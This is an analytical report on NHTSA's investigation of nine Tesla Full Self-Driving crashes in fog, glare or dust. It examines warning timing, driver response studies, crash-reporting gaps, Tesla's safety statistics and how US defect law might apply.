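Tesla's reasons are not public. NHTSA first asked about the alerts in November 2024, including which software versions introduced or removed each one. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE24031-01* (2024) gave Tesla until 31 January 2025 to answer that question. NHTSA may have learned of the new colour and the missing chime from Tesla's answer, but no public version of the answer has appeared.

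*Tesla Adds New UI When FSD Camera View is Obstructed*, an article on the enthusiast site Not a Tesla App, suggests an innocent explanation. According to the article, older versions of FSD could give several generic "degraded" warnings in quick succession, with sounds that distracted drivers more than they helped. The newer message names the camera with the limited view, and Model 3 and Model Y owners also get tips on improving visibility. This may not be the change NHTSA means, and the site was not reporting Tesla's own reasons.

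Still, nuisance warnings are a serious problem, because drivers who learn to ignore a chime about rain on a side camera may also ignore it when the forward cameras fail. It would be sensible to use a quiet yellow message for minor trouble and a loud red one when the driver must take over urgently.

The change would work only if the software could tell minor losses of vision from dangerous ones. If it rates a dangerous loss as minor, the driver now gets a silent message instead of a red one with a chime. Electrek calls the change "softening a warning", which accurately describes the alert itself. Whether the change made drivers less safe depends on what other alerts followed, and Tesla has published nothing on that.

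The change cannot explain the Arizona crash, which happened in November 2023. The public does not know which version of the alert each car had in the other eight crashes.

### How much warning an alert driver needs

Take a car doing 65 mph, or 29 metres per second, towards a stopped vehicle. The driver needs 1.5 seconds to react to a warning and get to the brake, a common assumption for someone who is paying attention, and then brakes at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. The distance needed to stop is

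d = vt + v²/(2a)

where v is the speed, t the response time and a the deceleration. The car covers about 44 metres before the brakes come on and another 60 while braking, so it needs about 104 metres. At 65 mph, that is 3.6 seconds of driving. A warning has to come at least that long before the car would otherwise hit the vehicle.

With three seconds' warning, the driver starts braking about 44 metres from the vehicle and hits it at about 34 mph. That can still kill someone standing in the road, but the car has lost nearly three quarters of its kinetic energy, so a slightly late warning is far better than none. A warning one second before impact does not reduce the impact speed, because the car hits the vehicle before the driver brakes.

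How useful the alerts were therefore depends on what NHTSA meant by "immediately before the crash". Alerts one second before a crash would have been useless for braking, but alerts three seconds before might have reduced the harm.

### How long supervising drivers take

A response time of 1.5 seconds is optimistic for someone who has not been driving, because they may have to look up, work out what the message means, find the hazard and move a foot to the pedal.

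In *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (2019), Bo Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies of drivers taking over from automation at Level 2 or above. The average take-over time was about 2.7 seconds, but averages in individual experiments ranged from under one second to almost twenty. Drivers responded faster in urgent situations and more slowly when holding a device or doing something that took their eyes off the road. They also responded faster to a sound or vibration than to a visual request alone or no request, which makes the missing chime a concern.

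Drivers take longer to resume control when the situation isn't urgent. For *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 people in a simulator at motorway speed to take back control when nothing dangerous was happening. The median time was about 4.6 seconds for participants who had been watching the road and about 6.1 seconds for those who had been reading. The slowest took more than 25 seconds. A yellow message about degraded performance probably feels more like this request than like an emergency.

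In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, reported on 14 people who each drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month and together covered about 12,000 miles on Autopilot. The cars gave them 3,858 reminders to pay attention, and the drivers responded in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the steering wheel. Nudging the wheel at a familiar prompt is easier than deciding to brake for something hidden in glare, but these drivers had no reason to hurry.

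None of these studies measured how long an FSD driver takes to respond to a visibility alert in glare, fog or dust. Their results still suggest that three seconds is a reasonable response time to compare with 1.5 seconds, and that 4.5 seconds is plausible for a driver who does not see the urgency at first. The table gives the car's speed when it hits the stopped vehicle, assuming the same starting speed and braking as before.

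| Warning before impact | Driver responds in 1.5 s | Driver responds in 3 s | Driver responds in 4.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 65 mph | 65 mph | 65 mph |
| 2 s | 57 mph | 65 mph | 65 mph |
| 3 s | 34 mph | 65 mph | 65 mph |
| 4 s | Stops in time | 47 mph | 65 mph |
| 5 s | Stops in time | 12 mph | 57 mph |
| 6 s | Stops in time | Stops in time | 34 mph |
| 7 s | Stops in time | Stops in time | Stops in time |

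The shortest adequate warning rises from 3.6 seconds to 5.1 and then 6.6. A three-second warning does not help a driver who takes three seconds to respond.

Small delays inside the car can also make a crash much faster. Suppose a dust cloud comes into view six seconds before the car would reach a lorry stopped inside it. The software takes two seconds to recognise the dust and half a second to sound the alert, which leaves the driver 3.5 seconds. A driver who responds in 1.5 seconds hits the lorry at about 12 mph. If the software takes one more second to confirm the dust, the same driver hits the lorry at about 47 mph.

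### What shortens or lengthens the time

The quick driver needs less warning if the vehicle ahead is moving. If that vehicle is travelling at a steady 45 mph, the Tesla has to slow by only 20 mph to avoid it, and the minimum warning falls from 3.6 seconds to about 2.1. If a wet road limits braking to 5 m/s², the minimum for a stopped vehicle rises to 4.4 seconds.

Swerving can take less time than stopping, but the driver has to know that the next lane or the shoulder is empty. In glare or dust, that may be impossible to see.

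The car can also give the driver more time by slowing down. If it slowed at a gentle 2 m/s² from the moment of the alert, a driver who took three seconds to respond would need about 116 metres to stop instead of 147. The longer the driver takes to respond, the more this helps, and if the alert is false, mild slowing is less dangerous than an emergency stop.

In a long bank of fog, the most useful time to warn drivers is when visibility drops, long before there is anything to hit, so that they can slow down. With only 50 metres of visibility, a driver who responds quickly can stop within that distance only from about 40 mph or less, and one who takes three seconds to respond only from about 29 mph or less. If the alert comes only when the software is about to lose track of a particular vehicle, it is too late for the driver to have chosen a safer speed. Dust blown suddenly across a road, or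 a bend that turns the car into low sun, may leave no time for an early warning.

### Why a supervising driver may not notice

People watch a machine less closely once it has worked well for a while. In another IIHS trial, run with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and published in 2020, 20 volunteers drove cars with driver assistance for a month. Those whose car could steer as well as control its speed were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel, at the end of the month as at the start. The sample was small and the car was a Volvo, but the pattern is familiar in research on automation.

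NHTSA found something similar when it investigated Autopilot. In 211 crashes, the front of a Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. NHTSA concluded that weak controls on the driver's attention "can lead to foreseeable driver disengagement" and avoidable crashes. These findings are about Autopilot, not Full Self-Driving, and because NHTSA was counting crashes, they do not show how common inattention is among all drivers. They also concern hazards that an attentive driver could have seen in time, which may not be true of all nine crashes here.

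Even an attentive driver gets little sign of trouble. FSD steers as smoothly towards a vehicle it has not detected as along an empty road. The screen shows the vehicles and people that the software has found, so where it has missed a vehicle, the screen shows clear road. Tesla cautions owners that the display may leave out things that FSD takes into account, so a driver who has read this might reasonably assume that the car has detected more than the screen shows.

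Warnings that usually work can make this worse. A CleanTechnica (2026) writer with plenty of experience of FSD knew that it would refuse to start or give a warning in some weather, but not that it was poor at recognising such conditions. One person's account proves little about drivers in general, but it is easy to see how a driver who has had a few rain warnings would start to take silence as a sign that the cameras are fine.

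Tesla's main safeguard against inattention is a cabin camera that checks, while FSD is engaged, that the driver's eyes are on the road and their hands are free to take over. A driver who keeps ignoring warnings loses FSD for the rest of the trip, and five such "strikeouts" bring a week's suspension. This system can catch someone reading messages, but a driver squinting into low sun with both hands ready would pass every check and still not know that the software could no longer detect the road.

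That driver may also be dazzled, as the one in Arizona apparently was. Then neither the driver nor the software can see what is ahead, and each may be relying on the other.

### What NHTSA thinks the drivers did not know

NHTSA wrote in July 2026 that the drivers "may have been unaware" of the conditions or of their duty to intervene. A timely alert would solve the problem for a driver who accepts the job of supervising but does not realize it is time to intervene. However, a driver who has misunderstood that job might see the alert and wait for the car to deal with it.

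In November 2024, when it had only four crashes, NHTSA wrote that drivers might not know they were responsible for choosing the "operational design domain", the conditions in which a system is designed to work. On that view, the mistake was using FSD in fog or low sun at all. NHTSA's newer wording puts more emphasis on what the driver knew during the drive.

NHTSA hedged both versions and has published no driver interviews or statements to support either. Only the Arizona driver's account is public, and it does not mention FSD. For now, the claim is best read as the agency's working theory. Late or missing alerts are consistent with it, but they are also consistent with a driver who knew the car needed watching and was looking at something else.

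To test the theory, NHTSA asked Tesla how well owners understand what FSD can do in poor visibility. It also asked which activities and hand positions are acceptable while FSD is on, and how they affect a driver's ability to intervene.

### What Tesla has told the public

NHTSA asked Tesla to assess fifteen public statements, fourteen of which are posts on the social network X. It asked whether each statement is accurate, whether it implies more automation than the car has, and whether Tesla has corrected it or plans to.

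Musk's claim that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" is the most relevant to the nine crashes. He was replying to a post with a video that described FSD as struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight. In the American edition of Tesla's manual, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* also warns that low visibility, such as from direct sun or fog, "can significantly degrade performance".

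NHTSA is investigating FSD for staying on without warning the driver when the cameras cannot see. Tesla would be describing part of that behavior if it defended the word "operate" by saying that FSD stays on in all conditions, whether or not it drives well in them.

In two other posts, Tesla wrote that FSD works wherever it is available and is not limited to perfect or "specific conditions". Neither post gives a driver heading into fog any reason to expect trouble, though both could fairly be read as boasts about city streets and roadworks.

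Several examples concern attention rather than weather. When someone asked whether drivers could text while using a recent version, Musk replied that they could, depending on the surrounding traffic. Tesla forbids handheld devices in its Dutch manual. Musk also shared a video of a driver making espresso with the seat leaned back and the steering wheel out of reach. That driver belongs, at best, in the right-hand column of the table above.

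NHTSA had raised the problem in a May 2024 email to Tesla, which the agency later attached to its first letter in this investigation. NHTSA said the company's posts conflicted with its stated message that drivers must stay in control. Tesla had pointed to an instructional YouTube video with about 212,500 views. One of the posts that worried NHTSA had 16 million views. In that post, Tesla shared a video whose driver admitted to not having noticed what was happening around the car. The cautious message was plainly reaching a smaller audience, although view counts don't show how many different people watched.

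The disagreement continued in 2025, when Topka, the director of ODI, wrote to Tesla about a feature that she feared would promote FSD to drowsy drivers (Topka, 2025). She also cited a public statement that an upcoming update would "reduce the need for driver attention", and asked whether Tesla still stood by its manuals, which told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and stay attentive.

The oldest of the fourteen posts on X dates from October 2024, and Musk's "all conditions" post from June 2025, according to the timestamps encoded in their web addresses. The Arizona crash happened almost a year before the oldest post, and at least four of the other crashes probably also came before it, so it would be wrong to blame the fifteen statements for all nine crashes. Earlier publicity may have influenced the drivers who crashed before October 2024, but there is no public evidence of what any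 of them had seen or believed.

Tesla's statement that FSD was not limited to "specific conditions" was also awkwardly timed. Tesla posted it on 29 March 2026, eleven days after NHTSA upgraded an investigation into how FSD performs in reduced visibility.

### Does the driver's duty answer the complaint?

In the Dutch manual, Tesla tells owners, "You are driving Model S at all times," and makes them responsible for the car's speed whether or not FSD is on. Owners in the Netherlands must watch a tutorial and pass a short quiz before they can use the system. In the American manual, Tesla requires drivers to be fully attentive and ready to act immediately.

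The SAE classification partly supports this. At Level 3, the car monitors the road and must alert the driver in time to take over, whereas safety at Level 2 is not meant to depend on such an alert. Tesla can argue that the visibility alert is an extra and that a late alert is no worse than none. Drivers can also easily see glare and fog through the windscreen, unlike most causes of software failure.

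This is a good argument about a driver's duty to slow down in fog, but it is less convincing when the driver can see a stopped vehicle and has to decide whether FSD has seen it too. Suppose FSD normally brakes for such a vehicle at a comfortable 3 m/s². From 65 mph, it has to start braking about 141 metres away. An attentive driver has no reason to intervene before then, because the car is behaving as it always does.

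If the driver waits one second past that point before deciding that something is wrong, and then takes the usual 1.5 seconds to brake hard, the car stops with about 8 metres to spare. If the driver waits two seconds instead, the car hits the vehicle at about 39 mph. In both cases the driver watches the road throughout and spends the extra time working out that the software has failed, which an earlier alert would have made unnecessary.

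Most drivers will learn to wait for FSD to respond, because waiting nearly always works. Tesla could reply that drivers should intervene sooner, whenever they are in any doubt, and some do. But a driver who brakes before FSD would normally respond will be doing much of the braking, which is hard to reconcile with how Tesla sells the system.

According to NHTSA, Tesla concluded in its December 2023 recall of Autopilot that the system's controls "may be insufficient" in some circumstances for a driver assistance system that needs constant supervision. The recall concerned how Autopilot kept drivers attentive, so it doesn't establish whether visibility alerts are adequate. But it does show that a car can do too little to help drivers supervise it, even when they have a duty to do so.

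The crash data might still help Tesla. If video shows a hazard in plain view for ten seconds while the driver looks at a phone, most people will blame the driver, with good reason. That would not make the alert adequate, because that driver is the one most likely to miss a silent yellow message and to look up if a chime sounded.

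## How complete the count is and what would make it a defect

NHTSA learned of all nine crashes from Tesla. It could count a crash in fog or glare only if Tesla learned of it, worked out that FSD was on, and gave the agency enough detail to show that visibility was poor. A crash could be missed at any of these steps, so there may well have been more than nine.

### Which crashes Tesla must report

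NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) contains the current rules, which took effect on 16 June 2025. A company must report a crash if a Level 2 system was on at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand and the crash had at least one of these results:

- someone died;
- someone went to hospital for treatment;
- a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user;
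- an airbag went off in any of the vehicles.

The company must report the crash within five calendar days of receiving notice of it. NHTSA defines notice as information from any source and in any form, including a signal from the car, a news story or a lawsuit. The company must report even if it has not verified the information. It must send an update if it learns something new, but NHTSA does not require it to look for more information.

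Under earlier versions of the order, companies also had to report a Level 2 crash if a vehicle needed towing. NHTSA dropped that requirement for Level 2 systems in 2025 but kept it for cars that drive themselves. If a Tesla on FSD hits the back of a van in fog and needs towing, but no airbag goes off and nobody goes to hospital, Tesla no longer has to report the crash. A late alert could easily lead to this kind of crash, because a driver who brakes at the last moment may still hit the van at a lower speed.

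The change makes it harder to judge from the reports whether a software update has worked, since fewer reports after June 2025 could reflect the narrower rule. Still, Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, counted 236 Tesla driver assistance crashes for July 2026, up from 135 in March. That total covers both Autopilot and FSD in all weather, and people may have been using both systems more.

### How Tesla learns of a crash

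Tesla's cars can send crash data over the mobile network, which gives the company an advantage over manufacturers that must wait for an owner to complain. Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* puts Tesla's share of the industry's driver assistance reports at about 85%, and this advantage may partly explain why the share is so high. Tesla also learns of crashes less directly. NHTSA's October 2025 audit letter lists sources that Tesla had named in its reports, including data privacy requests, employees, engineering reviews and the National Transportation Safety Board.

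The automatic route can fail in a serious crash. In a letter to NHTSA, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal noted that Tesla receives no data if the impact destroys the car's transmitter (Senator Markey's office, 2026). Tesla acknowledges that damage and poor mobile coverage can affect what data it captures. Tesla will probably learn of a fatal crash eventually from the police, the press or a lawyer, but they may not know that FSD was on. The police report on the Arizona crash, for example, did not mention it.

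### The audit of late reports

On 19 August 2025, NHTSA opened a separate case, AQ25002, described in *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025), after finding that Tesla had filed numerous reports several months or more after the crashes. Most were due within one or five days of Tesla receiving notice of the crash. Tesla submitted many of the late reports in a single batch and the rest on a rolling basis. It blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

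In its letter two months later, NHTSA asked about outages in the flow of data from the cars and about communication modules that may not have worked as designed. NHTSA understood that Tesla had been searching a backlog of "older data" for crashes it had missed, and asked whether the search was complete. Only that search could recover the missed crashes, because repairing the fault would help only with future ones. NHTSA also asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people, which the agency had read about in a newspaper.

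The audit list has 123 report numbers. It includes only one of the seven numbered crashes in the FSD investigation, 13781-7181. The reports on the other six, including the fatal crash, are absent. Reports 7184 to 7187 are also on the list, so Tesla may have filed those four and 7181 together after finding them in old data.

Tesla reported the fatal crash seven months after it happened, but whether the report was late depends on when Tesla had notice of the crash. If Tesla first learned of it in late June 2024, its report of 27 June was on time. If it had notice in November 2023, the report was more than six months late. The date of notice is not public. NHTSA asked Tesla for that date for every report on the list, but the list did not include the fatal crash. This suggests that NHTSA did not consider the report late, though the agency may have had other reasons for leaving it off.

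### "Data and labeling limitations"

Late reports eventually reach the database, but Tesla also told NHTSA during the preliminary evaluation that internal "data and labeling limitations" prevented it from identifying and analysing FSD crashes uniformly. NHTSA wrote that this could have led to under-reporting of relevant crashes during parts of the period it had asked about.

Neither NHTSA nor Tesla has publicly explained the limitations. Tesla's records may not always have distinguished FSD from Autopilot. It may also be that nobody had labelled the video for glare or fog, so a search for crashes in poor visibility would have missed some. In either case, Tesla could have filed an SGO report on time and still left the crash out when NHTSA asked for similar ones. The crash would then be in the public database, with nothing to connect it to this investigation.

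NHTSA says only that the limitation "could have" led to under-reporting. It has not estimated how many crashes are missing or said which months are affected. Still, the error is probably mostly undercounting. Closer study might remove a crash or two from the nine, but gaps in Tesla's records can only make the count too low.

### What redaction hides

NHTSA accepts confidentiality claims only for the narrative, the system's name and version, and the operational design domain field. Tesla claims confidentiality for all three on nearly every driver assistance report. Electrek calculated that Tesla withholds 99.9% of its narratives, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none.

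The field on the operational design domain should show whether Tesla considered its software designed for the conditions in which a car crashed. Answering "yes" for a crash in dense fog would make it harder for Tesla to argue that the driver should never have used FSD there, while answering "no" would raise the question of why the car had let the driver use it.

For each fatal crash that Electrek has matched to a redacted report, earlier public accounts had not mentioned driver assistance. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported further cases in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*. None of Electrek's summaries mentions glare, fog or dust, so they are not evidence of more crashes of the kind NHTSA is investigating. But they suggest that someone could read about such a crash in the local news without learning that FSD was involved.

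The two senators exaggerated when they complained that NHTSA lets Tesla redact "all details", since the speed, the type of road and much else remain visible. They had a stronger complaint about how NHTSA handles Tesla's confidentiality claims. The agency keeps the information secret until its chief counsel rules on a claim, and the senators saw no sign that it had used its power to reject Tesla's claims.

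Tesla can publish crash narratives when it chooses, as it did in May 2026 for all 17 crashes in its self-driving reports, which cover its robotaxis. Electrek concluded that the automated system was not at fault in most of those crashes. The driver assistance narratives might help Tesla in the same way, for instance if they described drivers who ignored a clear warning.

### Why nine crashes are not a rate

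Nine crashes among 3.2 million cars come to about 2.8 per million cars. This looks like a very low crash rate, but it isn't a rate in any useful sense. Many of those cars' owners may never have used FSD, and most of the driving was in clear conditions in which this failure could not occur. The useful figure is

crashes under FSD in poor visibility ÷ miles driven under FSD in poor visibility

and the number of miles is unknown. Suppose, purely for illustration, that Teslas covered 4 billion miles under FSD in the relevant period. If 0.1% of those miles were in bad glare, fog or dust, nine crashes would be 2.25 per million miles. If the share were 2%, the rate would be 0.11 per million miles, twenty times lower. Even with the exact mileage, nine is a small number to work with. If crashes occur at random, a count of nine is compatible with a long-run average of anywhere from about four to seventeen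 over the same mileage. To judge whether the rate was high, one would also need the rate for people driving similar cars in the same conditions.

In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly mileage going back to 1 July 2024. Tesla's answer, due on 12 August, will help but will have two gaps.

NHTSA did not ask Tesla for the number of miles driven in poor visibility. Tesla could estimate it from the time its detection system flagged poor visibility, but the estimate would omit any miles where the system failed to detect it. Comparing the cars' locations and headings with weather records and the sun's position would be better, though this would work poorly for a local cloud of dust.

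The other gap is in the dates. If report numbers follow the order of receipt, NHTSA already had reports on five of the nine crashes before July 2024, so at most four could have happened in the months covered by the mileage. Dividing all nine by those miles would therefore give a meaningless crash rate.

### Tesla's safety statistics and their critics

Tesla already publishes crash rates for FSD. In July 2025 its chief financial officer, Vaibhav Taneja, said a car on FSD was ten times safer, and Tesla now says it is seven times safer, or has about 85% fewer crashes. Reuters (2026) examined the method with 11 traffic safety researchers, ten of whom called the result misleading marketing.

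The largest error was that Tesla compared its own crashes in which an airbag went off with national crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, which are often less severe. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician at the University of Michigan, repeated the original calculation, which covered FSD and Autopilot, using airbag crashes on both sides. He found that Teslas using the systems went about three times as far between crashes as the average car, rather than the original ten times.

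Benedetti cautioned that even this did not mean FSD was three times safer. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average American vehicle 12.8, and newer cars of every make have better safety equipment. People use FSD mostly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile, and they can switch it off when the driving gets difficult. Tesla also leaves out crashes that happen more than five seconds after FSD turns off, while NHTSA's reporting rule covers crashes up to 30 seconds after. Tesla did not respond to Reuters' detailed questions.

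These criticisms are convincing, but neither the statistics nor the corrections are much use for judging FSD in fog or glare, because they are averages over all driving. In an invented example, people have one crash per million miles in clear conditions and three in poor visibility, while FSD has 0.3 and 12. If 1% of the miles are in poor visibility, people average 1.02 crashes per million miles and FSD about 0.42. FSD would then look more than twice as safe overall despite crashing four times as often as people in poor visibility. Likewise, proving that FSD is no safer than a person on average would not show that it fails in glare.

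Companies do not have to include mileage or fleet size in their SGO reports, so the reports alone do not provide enough information to calculate crash rates. According to the senators' letter, NHTSA has described the order as an early-warning tool not designed for comparing crash rates.

### What the law counts as a defect

NHTSA does not need a crash rate to order a recall. Under US law, it must show that a vehicle has a defect and that the defect creates an unreasonable risk of accidents or injuries. A defect can be in a vehicle's performance as well as in its materials or construction. Most of the detailed rules come from three old cases against General Motors.

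The leading case is the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), known as *Wheels*, about truck wheels that broke. The court held that the government can prove a defect by showing a significant number of failures in normal use, without proving what caused them. A judge summarised the rule in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987). "Significant" means more than trivial, and the number need not be a large percentage of the vehicles. Courts consider the failure rate, the rate for comparable parts and how important the part is to safety. Once the government has shown a significant number of failures, the manufacturer has to rebut the presumption of a defect.

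*Wheels* is also the main authority on misuse. The trial court in *United States v. General Motors Corporation* recorded that General Motors accepted that the number of failures was significant but blamed the owners. On appeal, the D.C. Circuit held that normal use includes misuse that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee. A manufacturer can avoid responsibility by proving that owners abused the vehicle grossly and unforeseeably.

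The D.C. Circuit's *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1977), known as *Pitman Arms*, dealt with whether a defect was related to safety. Pitman arms are part of the steering, and a driver can lose control of the car if one breaks. The majority thought the danger was so obvious that the government should have won without a trial.

General Motors won *United States v. General Motors (X-Car Lockup)* in the D.C. Circuit in 1988. The government alleged that the rear brakes of some compact cars locked too early and made them skid. But any car can skid, and the court said that a case resting on circumstantial evidence of poor performance was "starkly different" from one with many broken wheels.

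NHTSA has adapted these principles to software in an enforcement bulletin. In the bulletin's most far-reaching passage, quoted in Chemical Facility Security News (2016), NHTSA takes the view that if a software hazard has a known root cause, a defect exists even if nothing has yet failed on the road. NHTSA (2016) also wrote that a partly automated system may pose an unreasonable risk if it does not allow for a distracted driver who suddenly has to take over. The bulletin gives the agency's own view of its powers, and a court could disagree.

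### Applying the test to the nine crashes

Tesla would probably begin by pointing to the small number of crashes. In *Wheels*, the government obtained 2,361 reports of failed wheels from General Motors and sworn statements from 160 owners, according to a memo from the Center for Auto Safety. Nine crashes in a fleet of millions could look trivial by comparison. Tesla could also rely on the X-car case, because people crash in fog and glare in every make of car, and a collision in those conditions does not prove that anything in the car was broken.

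NHTSA has a good answer to the first argument. The wheels case was about broken wheels, whether or not anyone crashed. The equivalent failure here occurs whenever the detection system fails to detect poor visibility or warns too late. Most such failures would end harmlessly, and there could be thousands of them. If the false negative counts that NHTSA requested are high, the agency can argue that nine is only the number of failures known to have ended in a crash.

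The narrower definition of the alleged defect helps with the second argument. It is hard to prove that a car should have detected a lorry in a dust cloud, but its logs should record whether and when it gave an alert. A missing alert is therefore easier to treat as a defect, much like a broken wheel. Tesla could still dispute when the view became "degraded", because fog thickens gradually and no public standard specifies when a car must warn the driver.

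Tesla would point to the warnings in its manuals as a defence against claims of foreseeable misuse, and could argue that a driver who keeps going when blinded by glare is misusing any car. But a driver who takes the absence of an alert as a sign that the cameras are working is behaving predictably. Even the more extreme behaviour would be hard to call unforeseeable, because Musk shared the espresso video. NHTSA asked Tesla to list every form of misuse it considered during development and what it did about each. Tesla's answer could show what the company had foreseen.

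Without the false negative counts or the alert logs, nine crashes would probably be a weak case in court. The one death and the importance of the warning would help NHTSA, but it would have little evidence about failure rates or comparable systems. If Tesla's own tests show that the detector regularly misses dust or glare, the number of crashes would matter much less, and under its 2016 bulletin NHTSA could rely on the known cause of the hazard.

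### The Autopilot precedent

An earlier NHTSA investigation of Tesla's driver assistance led to a recall without a court ruling. The agency began investigating Autopilot in 2021 after a series of crashes into emergency vehicles, and later upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, EA22002. In December 2023 Tesla recalled the cars and changed the software to better detect and warn inattentive drivers.

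The evidence was much larger and included the 211 frontal crashes. NHTSA also published a separate list in the case of 14 fatal crashes between March 2019 and July 2023. Thirteen were frontal crashes into something in the car's path, and the other involved FSD. Four of the 14 have no SGO report number, so investigators had to find those crashes in other ways.

NHTSA has found fault with the car before, even though the driver was responsible for watching the road, and it could do the same where a driver gets no alert in fog. But if glare blinded the driver too, NHTSA would also have to show that an earlier warning would have helped.

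Reuters reported that as of May 2026, NHTSA was still investigating whether the changes Tesla made in the 2023 recall had solved the problem. NHTSA may not scrutinize an ordinary update in this way, which is one reason it matters whether Tesla declares its changes to the degradation detection system as a recall.
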